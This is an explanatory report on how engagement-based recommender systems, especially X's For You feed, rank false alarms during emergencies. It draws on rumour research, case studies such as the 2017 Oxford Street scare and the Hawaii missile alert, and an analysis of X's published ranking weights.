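# Recommender systems and false alarms during unfolding emergencies

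## What a false alarm is and how a feed chooses posts

A recommender system is the software that picks and orders the posts a social media user sees. Facebook, X, TikTok and YouTube all depend on one because each holds far more posts than anyone could read. When a flood or a shooting begins, many people open these feeds to find out what is happening, and some post warnings before the police or journalists have checked the facts. Some of those warnings are right, but others describe a danger that does not exist, and a recommender that favours posts likely to draw a reaction can show these false warnings to people far outside the author's own circle.

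### What counts as a false alarm

A false alarm is a claim that danger is present or imminent when it is not. The person who makes it may believe it. A week after the floods of 1955, the people of Port Jervis, New York, fled because of a rumour that a dam was about to break, according to the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor*. A false alarm may also be a hoax. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) recalls that in 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that a bomb had hit the White House and injured President Obama. The report frightened stock market investors. A claim of danger that turns out to be correct is a true warning, but it can look exactly like a false alarm when it is posted.

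Psychologists who study crowds use the phrase more narrowly. For *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022) searched a decade of British news for cases in which people fled together from a threat they had misperceived, such as the rush from London's Oxford Street in 2017. They found 126 incidents, and in 26 of them the reports clearly showed people running. On the wider definition, a false alarm may lead to flight, but many false alarms online do not.

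A false alarm is different from a false claim about a real emergency, though people often confuse the two. Suppose somebody attacks a crowd, and within an hour a post names the wrong man as the attacker. The post is wrong about who caused the danger, but the danger was real. Much of the evidence on how ranking treats falsehood in a crisis is about such claims. Amnesty International's *X's Recommender System Technical Explainer* (2025), for example, deals with false and hateful posts that followed a real attack in Southport, England.

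Applying that evidence to false alarms requires allowing for two differences. First, wrongly holding back a post can do more harm. If a platform holds back a post that correctly names a suspect, readers learn the name some hours late, but if it holds back a warning about a dam that then gives way, people may drown. Second, officials may have less to say at first. After a real attack, the police have an event to brief the press on. When nothing has happened, somebody must first establish that, and until then the authorities may well be silent.

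An influence campaign is defined by the intention and organisation behind its posts. *Digital Wildfires* (Webb, Burnap and colleagues, 2016) treats rumour and malicious information together because both can spread fast and do harm, and its examples include false information about candidates in US elections. A campaign of that kind may run for months without warning anyone of danger, whereas a false alarm may start with one frightened person using an ordinary account. The two can overlap. Shibutani thought that propagandists have trouble planting a rumour, because its content changes as people pass it on, and that they have apparently done better by exploiting rumours already in circulation. If he was right, a campaigner in an emergency has good reason to exploit a false alarm that somebody else started in good faith.

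### Why people pass on what they have not checked

Researchers mostly use the word "rumour" for any statement in circulation that nobody has yet confirmed and that matters to the people passing it on. In everyday speech a rumour is usually false, but the research definition leaves open whether the statement will prove true. Zubiaga and colleagues take this definition from the psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia. An unconfirmed warning that people are passing around is therefore a rumour, even if it goes on to save lives. DiFonzo and Bordia's *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (2007) adds that rumours arise in ambiguous or threatening situations and help people make sense of them and manage the risk.

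The best-known account of when rumours spread comes from a 1945 paper by the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They held that the amount of rumour on a subject grows with its importance to the people concerned, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Because the two are multiplied, there should be almost no rumour about a grave matter on which everybody has full and trusted information, or about a mystery that nobody cares about. In their account, ambiguity can come from a lack of news, contradictory news stories, or distrust of the people giving out the news.

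Their main example was Pearl Harbor. In February 1942 they asked about 200 college students whether American losses had been greater than the official report stated, and 68 percent thought so. President Roosevelt then gave a broadcast devoted to denying the rumours. Among students in a comparable group who had heard or read the speech, about 44 percent still believed them, so the denial persuaded roughly a third of the believers.

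Allport and Postman also thought that passing on a frightening story helps the teller explain and relieve their own anxiety. The teller feels less alone, and feels safer because other people are now "on the alert". People forward unchecked warnings to family groups for much the same reasons.

An analysis of 1,000 wartime rumours collected in 1942 found that 25 percent expressed fear and 66 percent expressed hostility towards some group. These categories resemble alarms and accusations against a supposed culprit. If similar proportions hold today, accusations would be more common than alarms in a crisis, but figures this old are not enough to assume that they do.

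The formula has long been used, though the evidence for it is fairly thin. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour in a girls' school and found that, when the situation was unclear, it spread much further if the issue was important. However, Zubiaga and colleagues describe two later studies in which the less important rumours spread more. Shibutani concluded that nobody had ever demonstrated the exact relationship, though the formula identified the variables that matter. Spiro and Starbird (2023), in *Rumors Have Rules*, still build on it in their framework for rumours in present-day crises. It seems safest to treat the formula as naming two conditions to look for, not as a quantity that a platform could calculate.

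In *Improvised News* (1966), Shibutani describes a rumour as a substitute for news that people build together when formal news channels fail in a crisis. They want more news than those channels supply, so they turn to one another, pool what they have seen and settle on whichever account seems most plausible. Allport and Postman, by contrast, studied rumour in the laboratory as a message that decays as it passes along a chain of people, each of whom forgets or distorts a little.

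He argued that how well the improvising works depends on how excited people are. When they are mildly excited, they weigh reports critically and end up with a reasonably accurate account. In a catastrophe they become less critical, new channels of communication appear, and they act on reports they would normally question. Seeing others act on a rumour makes it even more credible. In Port Jervis, some residents took it on themselves to shout the warning to anyone within earshot, although most people turned to friends and relatives first.

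Shibutani's account fits social media better in one respect. A repost keeps the original wording, so the message decays much less than in Allport and Postman's experiments, while people guess and piece events together publicly in the replies. Researchers in crisis informatics, the study of how people use information technology during emergencies, have adopted his view. Starbird (2016), for instance, treats expressions of uncertainty in tweets about a crisis as part of a collective attempt to make sense of it. Shibutani also observed that demand for unofficial news rises when people know about censorship, so simply suppressing rumours may backfire.

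Neither theory requires people to be foolish. Barr and colleagues point out that official British advice for a terrorist attack is to run first, and that caution can make sense when the facts are uncertain. They also note that people in emergencies usually underestimate the risk. False alarms are the less common mistake, and a measure that made everyone slower to believe warnings would make people underestimate risk even more.

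### How a recommender picks the posts

A platform would like to show each user posts that will keep them content and coming back, but nobody can measure that for one post at one moment. The platform can measure whether the user clicked, replied or kept watching, and it gets that feedback for every post it shows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives this as the reason nearly every large platform makes predicted engagement the core of its ranking. Engagement here means any such immediate reaction, and engagement ranking means ordering posts by how likely the user is to react. The part of the system that orders the posts is often called the ranker.

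X published the code for its main "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's documentation for the May release (2026) describes the steps the feed uses to choose posts. Other large feeds follow broadly similar steps.

To gather candidate posts, the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, then searches everyone else's posts for ones that resemble what the user has reacted to before. A post recommended to someone who does not follow its author is called an out-of-network post. In a second paper, which compares the feeds of five platforms, the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that only half of the For You candidates come from sources the user has chosen. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, Facebook also mixes in public posts from pages and groups the user may not follow.

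For each candidate post, a model estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost, click on or linger over it. X's model also estimates the chance that the user will mute or block the author or report the post. Facebook uses more than 100 such models, according to Meta, and one of them predicts how many further comments a post will attract if the user comments on or shares it.

The system combines its predictions into a single score for each post, giving some reactions more weight than others and lowering the score for hostile ones. It then sorts the candidate posts by score. X also adjusts the scores to keep one author from filling the screen.

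X filters out some posts before scoring, including duplicates, posts past a certain age and posts from accounts the user has blocked. After scoring, it removes deleted posts, spam and gore.

None of the predictions or filters X lists concerns whether a post is true. The company does run classifiers for spam and policy violations, but a sincere, politely worded warning may not trigger either. The model also scores each candidate post independently of the others in the batch, so a denial from the fire service does not lower the score of the alarm it denies, even when both are candidates for the same screen. Among the thousands of inputs to Facebook's system, Meta lists whether one of its fact-checking partners has rated the post false, but that signal is available only after a partner has checked the claim.

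A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, without using predictions. Facebook still offers one in its Feeds tab. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that people usually use "chronological" to mean a feed of posts that the accounts a user follows have written or reshared. Twitter worked almost entirely this way until 2016. A false alarm can also spread quickly through such a feed, but a person has to decide to pass it on at every step. Out-of-network recommendation can show the alarm to users even if no account they follow has posted or reshared it.

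Ranking also changes how long a post stays in view. In a time-ordered feed, an alarm moves down as newer posts appear above it, and it moves down faster when people are posting more. A ranked feed may keep the alarm near the top for hours, or may bury a warning that a time-ordered feed would have shown at once. Position matters a lot because people stop scrolling. Instagram reported in 2016 that its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds.

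### The first hour

Suppose two posts go up on the same evening, each saying that a dam upstream is failing and that people in the valley should leave. Only one of the dams is failing. Neighbours ask for details under both posts, and relatives in other cities share them. Allport and Postman expected talk to spread under these conditions, when the matter is grave and the facts are unclear. The ranker works from those reactions, and its records of the two posts may be nearly identical.

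The evidence suggests that users' replies seldom expose a false alarm early enough to help. Zubiaga and colleagues collected 330 Twitter threads, each started by a rumour, from nine news events. Journalists judged that 159 of the rumours turned out to be true and 68 false, while 103 remained unresolved. Users readily denied false rumours once someone had debunked them, but before that they tended to support every rumour, true or false. Earlier studies had disagreed about how readily users challenge false rumours. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, researchers counted one tweet debunking false rumours for every tweet supporting them. For three false rumours after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, supporting tweets outnumbered debunking ones by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1.

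An author's reputation also doesn't reliably show whether a post is true. In the study by Zubiaga and colleagues, news organisations tended to write with certainty and cite evidence, but their posts often turned out to be based on unverified information and led to false rumours.

False rumours, which a platform most needs to identify, take longer to resolve than true ones. Among the rumours for which the journalists could find a tweet that settled the question, the median true one took about two hours to resolve and the median false one more than 14. A platform will therefore usually have to rank an alarm in its first hour without knowing whether it is true. Holding back everything unverified would have been a poor rule for these threads, since it would have caught more than two true rumours for every false one among those eventually resolved. The ratio could be quite different for alarms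 alone, because 302 of the 330 threads came from shootings, a siege, unrest and an air crash that had really happened.

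## How false alarms start and grow: evidence from real cases

On the afternoon of 24 November 2017, hundreds and possibly thousands of people in central London fled because they wrongly believed there was a gunman. *The Oxford Street False Alarm, 24th November 2017* (Bell, Drury and Barr, 2023) reconstructs the incident from interviews, videos, news reports, social media posts and meetings with transport officials. This account lets us compare what made the crowd run with what people were posting.

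### Oxford Street by the clock

At about 16:35 on Black Friday, the busiest shopping day of the year, two men bumped into each other on a packed Underground platform at Oxford Circus and began to fight. Britain had suffered five terrorist attacks since March, four of them in London, and the official threat level was "severe". Some passengers thought they heard gunshots, somebody pressed the emergency button, and an announcement told everyone to leave. At around the same time, an escalator belt slipped with a loud bang.

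The times below come from Bell and colleagues, except the time of the first video, which comes from the Jersey Evening Post's *Oxford Circus shooting scare how it unfolded on social media* (2017).

| Time | In the streets and stations | On Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| 16:35 | Fight on the platform; passengers start to flee | |
| 16:37–16:38 | Two police forces receive reports of gunfire; armed officers arrive within a minute | |
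| 16:43 | Crowds spread out from the station | One of the earliest posts, a video of commuters leaving the station |
| 16:56 | | British Transport Police announce that the station is closed while they respond to an incident |
| 17:00 | People hide in shops, pubs and cafes | The singer Olly Murs tells everyone to get out of Selfridges, a department store, because of gunshots |
| 17:07–17:08 | Selfridges empties | The Metropolitan Police tell people on Oxford Street to go into a building |
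| 17:15–17:16 | At Bond Street station, people scramble down an escalator that is going up | The Metropolitan Police say they are responding as if the incident is terrorism |
| 17:42 | Many people are still sheltering | The Metropolitan Police say they have found no trace of suspects, shots or casualties |
| 17:47 | Both stations have reopened | Transport for London announces the reopening |
| 18:04 | Police end the operation | The Metropolitan Police tell people they can leave the buildings |

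Sixteen people needed medical attention. Ambulance crews discharged seven at the scene and took nine to hospital, one of them to a major trauma centre with leg injuries. The two men from the platform came forward the next day, and the police released them without charge.

Transport for London established within about two minutes that nobody on the platform had a gun, but it let the evacuation continue so that staff could regain control of the station. By then the police were receiving about 600 emergency calls, many from people above ground, and the platform check could not rule out a shooting in the street. Almost an hour passed before the police could tell the public that they had found nothing.

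Among the early posts reported by the Jersey Evening Post, one user wrote that people were shouting about a bomb, another that he was hiding from a man with a gun, and a third that he had no idea what everyone was running from. Posts like these got tens or hundreds of shares. Murs had nearly eight million followers, and the newspaper counted over 4,000 retweets of his warning, though Bell and colleagues later recorded 1,482. A few minutes after the warning, he wrote that he was not sure what had happened, but that people were screaming and running for the exits.

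Journalists added to the alarm. Kay Burley, a Sky News presenter, posted that there was a man with a gun in Oxford Street, according to the student newspaper Roar News. Mail Online reported a lorry surrounded by police with blood on the ground. The Journal, an Irish news site, found that this story came from a ten-day-old tweet about a window cleaner who had fallen from a building. More than 1,000 people shared the story before Mail Online deleted it and later published an apology, which HuffPost UK's *Meet The First Person You Should Listen To On Twitter* reproduced. *Microblog Analysis as a Programme of Work* (2015) had warned that news organisations or emergency services can pick up an unverified statement and give it credibility.

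### What spread through the crowd and what spread online

Twitter did not start the alarm. People had already fled the platform and called the police before the earliest known posts appeared.

Most of those who ran had not heard anything like a shot either. *Explaining a collective false alarm* (Barr, Drury and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 39 people who had been in the area. Only four thought they had heard gunshots, while 20 first noticed something was wrong when they saw crowds running. Thirty said they saw or heard fear in the people around them. One woman said, "you don't ignore (a load of) screaming people running towards you".

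The researchers explain this as social appraisal, in which people use other people's emotions to judge their situation. Seeing the police had a similar effect. Many of the 25 interviewees who saw officers took their firearms, stab vests and large numbers as evidence of a terrorist attack, although some found their presence reassuring. The police were there because members of the public had called them, so the public and the police reinforced each other's fears.

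Experiments support the idea that people are more likely to treat an unclear sound as a threat when they see a crowd flee. The University of Sussex's *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats* describes one in which participants watched an animated shopping street and heard a loud noise. When nobody in the animation fled, participants chose to run only if the noise clearly resembled a gunshot, but when the crowd fled, they chose to run even if the noise was ambiguous. In other experiments, participants perceived more danger when the people running belonged to a group they identified with. If the same holds online, people may take an alarm from a neighbour or a fellow student more seriously than one from a stranger, though these experiments did not test posts.

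Phones played a smaller part in the interviewees' accounts. A few first heard of an attack, or became sure of one, from a phone call or something someone shouted. Some checked Twitter while they hid, but others could not get a signal. The interviews took place more than four years after the event, so people may have forgotten some of what they read. But the researchers recruited 23 of the 39 interviewees through social media, which should have made the sample more likely to include people who relied on it.

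Twitter may still have made the alarm larger once it was under way. Murs's post reached people who were searching for information, and the Sussex researchers report that high-profile tweets were associated with the larger false alarms. They also note that nobody knows how many of the people posting or reading were near Oxford Street. By the Jersey Evening Post's count, about 70 percent of the tweets came from the UK and 10 percent from the United States, so many of the people who saw the alarm were too far away to flee.

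Some stories circulated both on the street and online. One interviewee heard, while leaving the station, that a van was mowing people down, and Mail Online reported a lorry. The two stories may have started independently, since attackers had used vehicles three times in London that year.

Eriksson Krutrök and Lindgren (2022), in *Social media amplification loops and false alarms*, studied tweets with the hashtags #oxfordstreet and #oxfordcircus. These peaked at about 2,750 a minute within the first hour. The Jersey Evening Post counted tweets that used #oxfordstreet or tagged the Metropolitan Police, and its figures reached only about 4,000 in ten minutes. Estimates of an online alarm's size evidently depend a lot on the search terms.

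The most shared tweet in Eriksson Krutrök and Lindgren's data was the Metropolitan Police's 17:16 message about responding as if to terrorism, which users retweeted 7,947 times. The statement was accurate, but a frightened reader could easily take it as confirmation of an attack. After the two police forces, the influential accounts included Murs, the Daily Mail and the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, who was not there but blamed Islamist terrorists.

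Eriksson Krutrök and Lindgren use "amplification loops" to mean that users' behaviour and the platform's design reinforce each other, so that alarming posts draw attention and produce more posts. However, they observed only what users did. Tweets and retweet counts do not show which posts the ranker displayed to users, or how many people would have seen those posts in a time-ordered feed. In Andersson (2022), *Risk of social media creating ambiguity in acute crises*, Eriksson Krutrök argues that recommendation algorithms mix old and new information when users need the latest. That is plausible, since Twitter had started ranking its feed the year before the case, but it is an interpretation, because the data did not measure the algorithm's effect.

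Earlier London scares show that a false alarm can grow on Twitter with hardly any ranking. In May 2010, when Twitter still showed posts in time order, rumours of bombs in Aldgate continued long after the police had declared a false alarm, according to Global Dashboard's *The bomb that wasn't (updated)* (2010). A journalist inside the police cordon had posted convincing details she had heard from people there. In January 2011, Londoners told one another to stay indoors because of a rumoured shooting in Oxford Street. Baxter (2011), in *In defence of healthy mistrust*, traced the rumour partly to a police training exercise and partly to a tweet about a fashion shoot.

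### Ten years of British false alarms

Barr and colleagues' ten-year review shows how typical Oxford Street was. They screened the headlines of 5,146 articles and kept 169 reports of people reacting together to a nonexistent threat. Follow-up searches on each incident brought the total to 626 articles. They classed an incident as "urgent" only if they could confirm from more than one article that people had run.

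The researchers found 126 incidents, including 66 in London and 18 in Manchester. Many of the urgent ones had trivial causes, such as a menu board falling over in a shopping centre or a phone charger exploding at a station. Fleeing injured 19 people over the decade, 16 of them around Oxford Street. The Oxford Street incident was therefore unusually large and harmful, even if it began in an ordinary way.

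Ten of the 26 urgent incidents happened in 2017. The researchers compared the yearly totals with the official threat level and with real terrorist attacks. The number of attacks in Britain matched the totals poorly, since 2014 had five more attacks than 2017 but far fewer false alarms. The number of people killed matched better, with peaks in 2013, 2017 and 2019.

Attacks abroad seemed to increase false alarms only when British people felt that they could have been the victims. False alarms increased after the Islamist attacks in France in 2015, but not after the far-right terrorist Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. The interviews fit this explanation. Of the 39 people interviewed, 36 remembered knowing about recent attacks, and every attack they named was Islamist.

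The researchers draw on signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether an unclear signal means anything. A person can err by missing a real threat or by reacting to a harmless noise. When attacks have been frequent and missing one could be fatal, it makes sense to react to weaker evidence, even though that produces more false alarms.

The review has only ten yearly totals, which the researchers compared by eye on graphs. Newspapers may be more likely to report a scare when terrorism is in the news, which would exaggerate the link between terrorism and false alarms. If the link is real, false alarms are most likely in the same periods when another attack is most plausible, so a platform could not treat a run of recent false alarms as a reason to dismiss the next warning.

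### Why the researchers reject "panic"

News reports called the Oxford Street incident a "mass panic" and a "stampede". The Sussex researchers avoid both words except in quotations. They argue that calling a crowd panicked means judging its fear unreasonable in hindsight, using information that nobody in the crowd had. The label also does not explain why people became afraid.

Many interviewees described looking for more evidence before they acted, although the word "panic" suggests that people stop thinking. One man kept asking what was happening even after he saw people running and screaming. Two others watched several groups run past before they decided to join in. According to official guidance on recognising an attack, a crowd moving in one direction may be the first sign of it.

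"Panic" is also misleading because it suggests that everyone behaves in the same uncontrolled and selfish way. Twenty of the 39 ran, 14 hid, others walked away, and one ignored the incident. Shop staff let strangers in despite fearing that one might be an attacker. In the ten-year review, reports mentioned pushing, trampling or similar behaviour in fewer than half of the urgent incidents. When interviewees used the word "panic", they mostly meant urgency and fear. One man said he meant how fast people moved and the looks on their faces.

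People did push at shop doors and on the Bond Street escalators, and they helped one another less than crowds have in some real attacks. The researchers think this was because nobody knew where the danger was, so people had little sense of facing it together. Interviewees had an obvious reason to present their behaviour as sensible, and the researchers accept that some of what people recalled about their earlier fears may be hindsight. However, the videos, which do not depend on memory, show the same variety of behaviour.

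The disagreement affects how to respond to a false alarm. If people are reasoning from poor evidence, they need better evidence, such as a statement of which places the police have searched and what they found. If crowds simply panicked, the main task would be to keep frightening posts away from them.

### When officials are silent or wrong

For the first half hour on Oxford Street, the police told the public little except that there was an incident at the station. Bell and colleagues found that rumour and social media began to fill the information gap. *Distress and rumor exposure on social media during a campus lockdown* (Jones, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) examined a similar gap after a real shooting at an American university, where there were false rumours of several gunmen.

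A week later, 3,890 students who had been in the lockdown completed a survey. Those who had received conflicting information reported more acute stress, and those who had relied on Twitter for critical updates had seen more conflicting information. The link with stress was small (standardised coefficient 0.07). The survey also cannot show whether the stress or the conflicting information came first, because anxious students may have searched harder and found more rumours. In a second study, the researchers followed tweets by a sample of the university's Twitter followers over five hours and found that negative emotion rose while there were no official updates. As with Oxford Street, the data do not show what any ranker contributed.

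An official statement can fill the information gap only if it is correct. At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The warning told people to seek shelter immediately and said this was not a drill. There was no missile, and an employee had sent the live alert during an exercise. The agency had not prepared a cancellation message.

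The agency posted on Twitter at 8:20 that there was no threat, but phones did not receive a correction until 8:45. For those 25 minutes, people who happened to see the post knew more than those who had only the official alert. Governor David Ige later admitted that he had been slow to post a correction because he did not know his Twitter login.

Murthy and colleagues (2019), writing for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, analysed 14,530 tweets from the 38 minutes before and the 38 minutes after the correction. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the warning, passed it on and looked for confirmation. After it, many attacked the authorities, said they had not known what to do, or wrote that they would not trust the next alert. A feed that automatically promoted official warnings would have promoted this one, and users who questioned it would have been right.

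### Whether crowds correct rumours

If users reliably challenged false alarms, a platform could use their replies as an early warning. Much of the hope for this came from *Twitter Under Crisis* (Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo, 2010), which compared seven claims that proved true with seven that proved false on Twitter after that year's earthquake in Chile. Denials made up only 0.3 percent of the tweets that took a side on the true claims, but about half for the false ones. A large share of denials was therefore a good sign that a claim was false.

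Their examples included a true report that a tsunami had struck the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao, and false reports of a tsunami warning in Valparaíso and an eruption of the Villarrica volcano. The Chilean navy made the opposite mistake to Hawaii's by calling off its tsunami warning while waves were still reaching the coast.

The Chilean ratios cover the whole period in which people discussed each claim. Zubiaga and colleagues found that users mostly deny a rumour after someone has debunked it, so the denials may come too late to help in the first hour. Crowds did much worse after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) recounts an analysis of the most viral Twitter content after the attack, of which 29 percent was rumours and fake content, 51 percent was opinions and comments, and about a fifth was true information.

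Later researchers studied how people correct rumours, instead of only counting denials. For *A Closer Look at the Self-Correcting Crowd*, Arif, Starbird and colleagues (2017) traced corrections on Twitter in two crises and interviewed 15 of the people involved. Users disagreed about whose job it was to check a claim, and their ideas about who was reading affected whether and how they corrected it. Some corrected others publicly, while some dealt only with their own mistakes. Deleting a post, as Robinson and Mail Online both did with tweets about Oxford Street, stops it from spreading further but does not tell people who have already read it that it was false.

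A denial may work better when it comes from an organisation with direct knowledge. *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians* (Andrews, Fichet, Starbird and colleagues, 2016) examines a rumour from January 2015 that hijackers had seized a WestJet airliner. Flight-tracking sites had shown the aircraft sending the code for a hijacking. WestJet denied the hijacking on Twitter, users shared the denial, and the rumour faded. The airline could contact its crew, whereas the police on Oxford Street had to search a whole district before they could deny anything.

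### Hoax calls and synthetic images

The Oxford Street false alarm began with a mistake, but hoaxers set off a series of alarms at American universities in August 2025, as students returned for the new term. On 21 August, callers reported gunmen at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga and at Villanova University in Pennsylvania. Around a dozen campuses had received similar calls by the end of the month, some with the sound of gunfire in the background.

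The hoaxers convinced emergency services that the threat was real, and universities then sent alerts telling students to run, hide or barricade their doors. The hoaxers did not need a large online following because students forwarded the alerts and posted videos of armed police on campus. The alerts and videos were authentic, so checking the accounts or the footage would not have exposed the hoax. At the University of South Carolina, people also shared images of someone who seemed to be carrying a rifle but was carrying an umbrella.

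Image generators have made it easier to fake visual evidence of danger. In May 2023, verified Twitter accounts spread an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and the US stock market dipped briefly before the local fire department denied there had been an explosion. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, another apparently AI-generated picture seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, halted trains until staff had inspected the bridge and found it intact. The closure lasted about an hour and a half in the middle of the night and delayed 32 trains.

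Fake pictures were common in emergencies before image generators existed. Gupta, Lamba and colleagues (2013), in *Faking Sandy*, identified 10,350 tweets containing fake images of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, and 86 percent of them were retweets. Hoaxers then mostly had to edit a photograph or reuse an old one, so a checker could expose the fake by finding the original. A generated image may have no original to find. Hoaxers can also generate a picture of damage to a particular bridge within minutes of an earthquake, even if no old pictures of damage there exist.

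Software that detects AI images would help with only some of these cases. It might have raised doubts about the bridge image, but the umbrella, the fleeing shoppers and the armed police were all real. An authentic video of people running shows that they are afraid, but not whether they have good reason to be.

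## How an engagement ranker scores an alarm in its first hours

The tweets about Oxford Street don't show what the ranker did with them. Outsiders can investigate that question further on X than on other platforms, because the company has published much of the code behind its For You feed. The company, then called Twitter, released a first version in March 2023 and updated it in July 2023 and September 2025. In January 2026 it published a rewritten system, and in August 2026 it added the weights that determine how much each kind of reaction counts.

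### From posting to the screen

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, give the most detailed account of how the code treats a single post. They examined X's September 2025 release, which has about 615,000 lines, by starting from the finished feed and tracing each part back to the code that produces it. They set aside the large amount of old code in the release that the feed no longer used.

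They followed a reply by a paying user as the system considered it for someone who does not follow that user. Suppose the reply says that a dam has failed. It goes through these steps:

1. About 35 sources look for posts by accounts the viewer does not follow. With the posts from accounts the viewer does follow, the system has some 1,700 candidates.
2. The system discards the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or if the viewer has already seen it.
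3. It looks up information about the post and its author, including whether the author has paid for a blue check mark.
4. A model called Navi estimates the probability of 15 different reactions, and the system combines them into a score.
5. The system multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. The reply keeps about 56 percent of its score.
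6. If X has switched them on, four filters remove posts that its language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.
7. The system arranges the remaining posts among advertisements and other material, such as suggestions of accounts to follow.

The release does not define Grok's labels, so nobody outside X can tell whether a warning about a gunman would count as violent. It also omits the Navi model. All 30 scoring weights in the code are set to zero because X sets the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 gaps of this kind. Their audit shows what the code can do, but not which parts X had switched on.

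They did not examine the 2026 system. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, describes broadly similar steps. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, makes about 60 predictions for each, and shows the viewer 35. The age limit for a post now depends on where the system found it. Posts from strangers still lose a quarter of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows.

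The system also gives small accounts a chance to be seen, which can help an alarm from an unknown account find its first viewers. If the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views, the system can lift the post to around fifteenth place in somebody's feed. It lifts one such post at a time.

X also checks posts more strictly when they come from accounts a user doesn't follow. According to the blog, posts from followed accounts skip 26 checks that other posts must pass. Some of these checks use spam classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though they also catch innocent posts. An alarm may therefore reach only its author's followers. For Brazil's 2026 elections, X added a filter that keeps certain posts out of recommendations but treats posts from followed accounts differently. X can evidently change what it recommends for a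 particular event without deleting anything.

### The score and its weights

The score is a weighted sum, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write in this form:

S = Σ w·p

For each kind of reaction, the system multiplies p, the estimated probability that this viewer will react that way, by w, the weight X has given that reaction. It then adds up the results. In January 2026 X replaced the model that estimates the probabilities with one adapted from Grok, but Li and Gao note that X kept the weighted sum.

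Amnesty International lists the main weights from 2023, and Social Media Today reports those that X published in August 2026.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copying the link to the post | | 20 |
| Quoting the post or sending it privately | | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |
| Mute, block or "not interested" | −74 for all of them together | −59, −31 and −43 |

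In 2023 a predicted reply weighed 27 times as much as a predicted like, and by August 2026 it weighed 10 times as much. The highest weight in 2023 was 75, for a reply that the post's author would then react to.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will do something, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. It is therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes, a claim many repeated after the August release. Rare reactions also need large weights to have any effect, since their probabilities are tiny.

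X may well have changed the weights since August. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms adjust them frequently and that Twitter updated its list soon after the first release. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) doubted that the January code would help anyone understand how X works. The August release addresses part of that criticism. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could now run some of the ranking systems themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the same code on its servers.

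### A worked example

Suppose the ranker is choosing between an alarm and a police statement denying it. The probabilities below are made up to show the arithmetic, and the example counts only replies, reposts and likes.

| | Alarm | Police denial |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a reply | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Probability of a repost | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Probability of a like | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.455 | 0.1175 |
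| Score with a reply weight of 5.0 | 0.200 | 0.075 |

With the 2023 weights, the alarm's score is 13.5 × 0.03 + 1.0 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.455, and the denial's is 13.5 × 0.005 + 1.0 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.1175. The alarm therefore scores 3.9 times as high. Lowering the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 reduces that ratio to 2.7.

The feed sorts posts by score, so even a small lead puts the alarm above the denial. The ratios of 3.9 and 2.7 don't measure how many more people see the alarm, but later adjustments are less likely to reverse a large lead. If the viewer follows the police but not the alarm's author, the alarm loses a quarter of its score and still ranks above the denial under both sets of weights.

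The alarm outscores the denial only because it is assumed to be more likely to draw a reply. If the two were equally likely to draw one, both would score 0.455. The assumption seems reasonable, since people reply to an alarm to ask where the danger is and whether the report is true, but it needs testing on real alarms. Researchers also disagree about what a reply signals. Li and Gao, for example, count it as a sign of thoughtful engagement.

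Cutting the reply weight may not help much if other weights raise the alarm's score. Worried people often send warnings to relatives on other apps, and X now gives a copied link a weight of 20. If the viewer also had a 1 percent chance of copying the alarm's link, the alarm's score would double from 0.200 to 0.400. People might copy a link to the denial too, so nobody can tell from the weights alone which post would gain more.

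X has also raised the reply weight for friends' posts. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in August 2026 that angry replies had been causing users to see more "ragebait", and that X had responded the month before by boosting predicted replies to friends' posts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as calling this a 15-fold boost. But according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20, when two users follow each other and one of them writes an original post.

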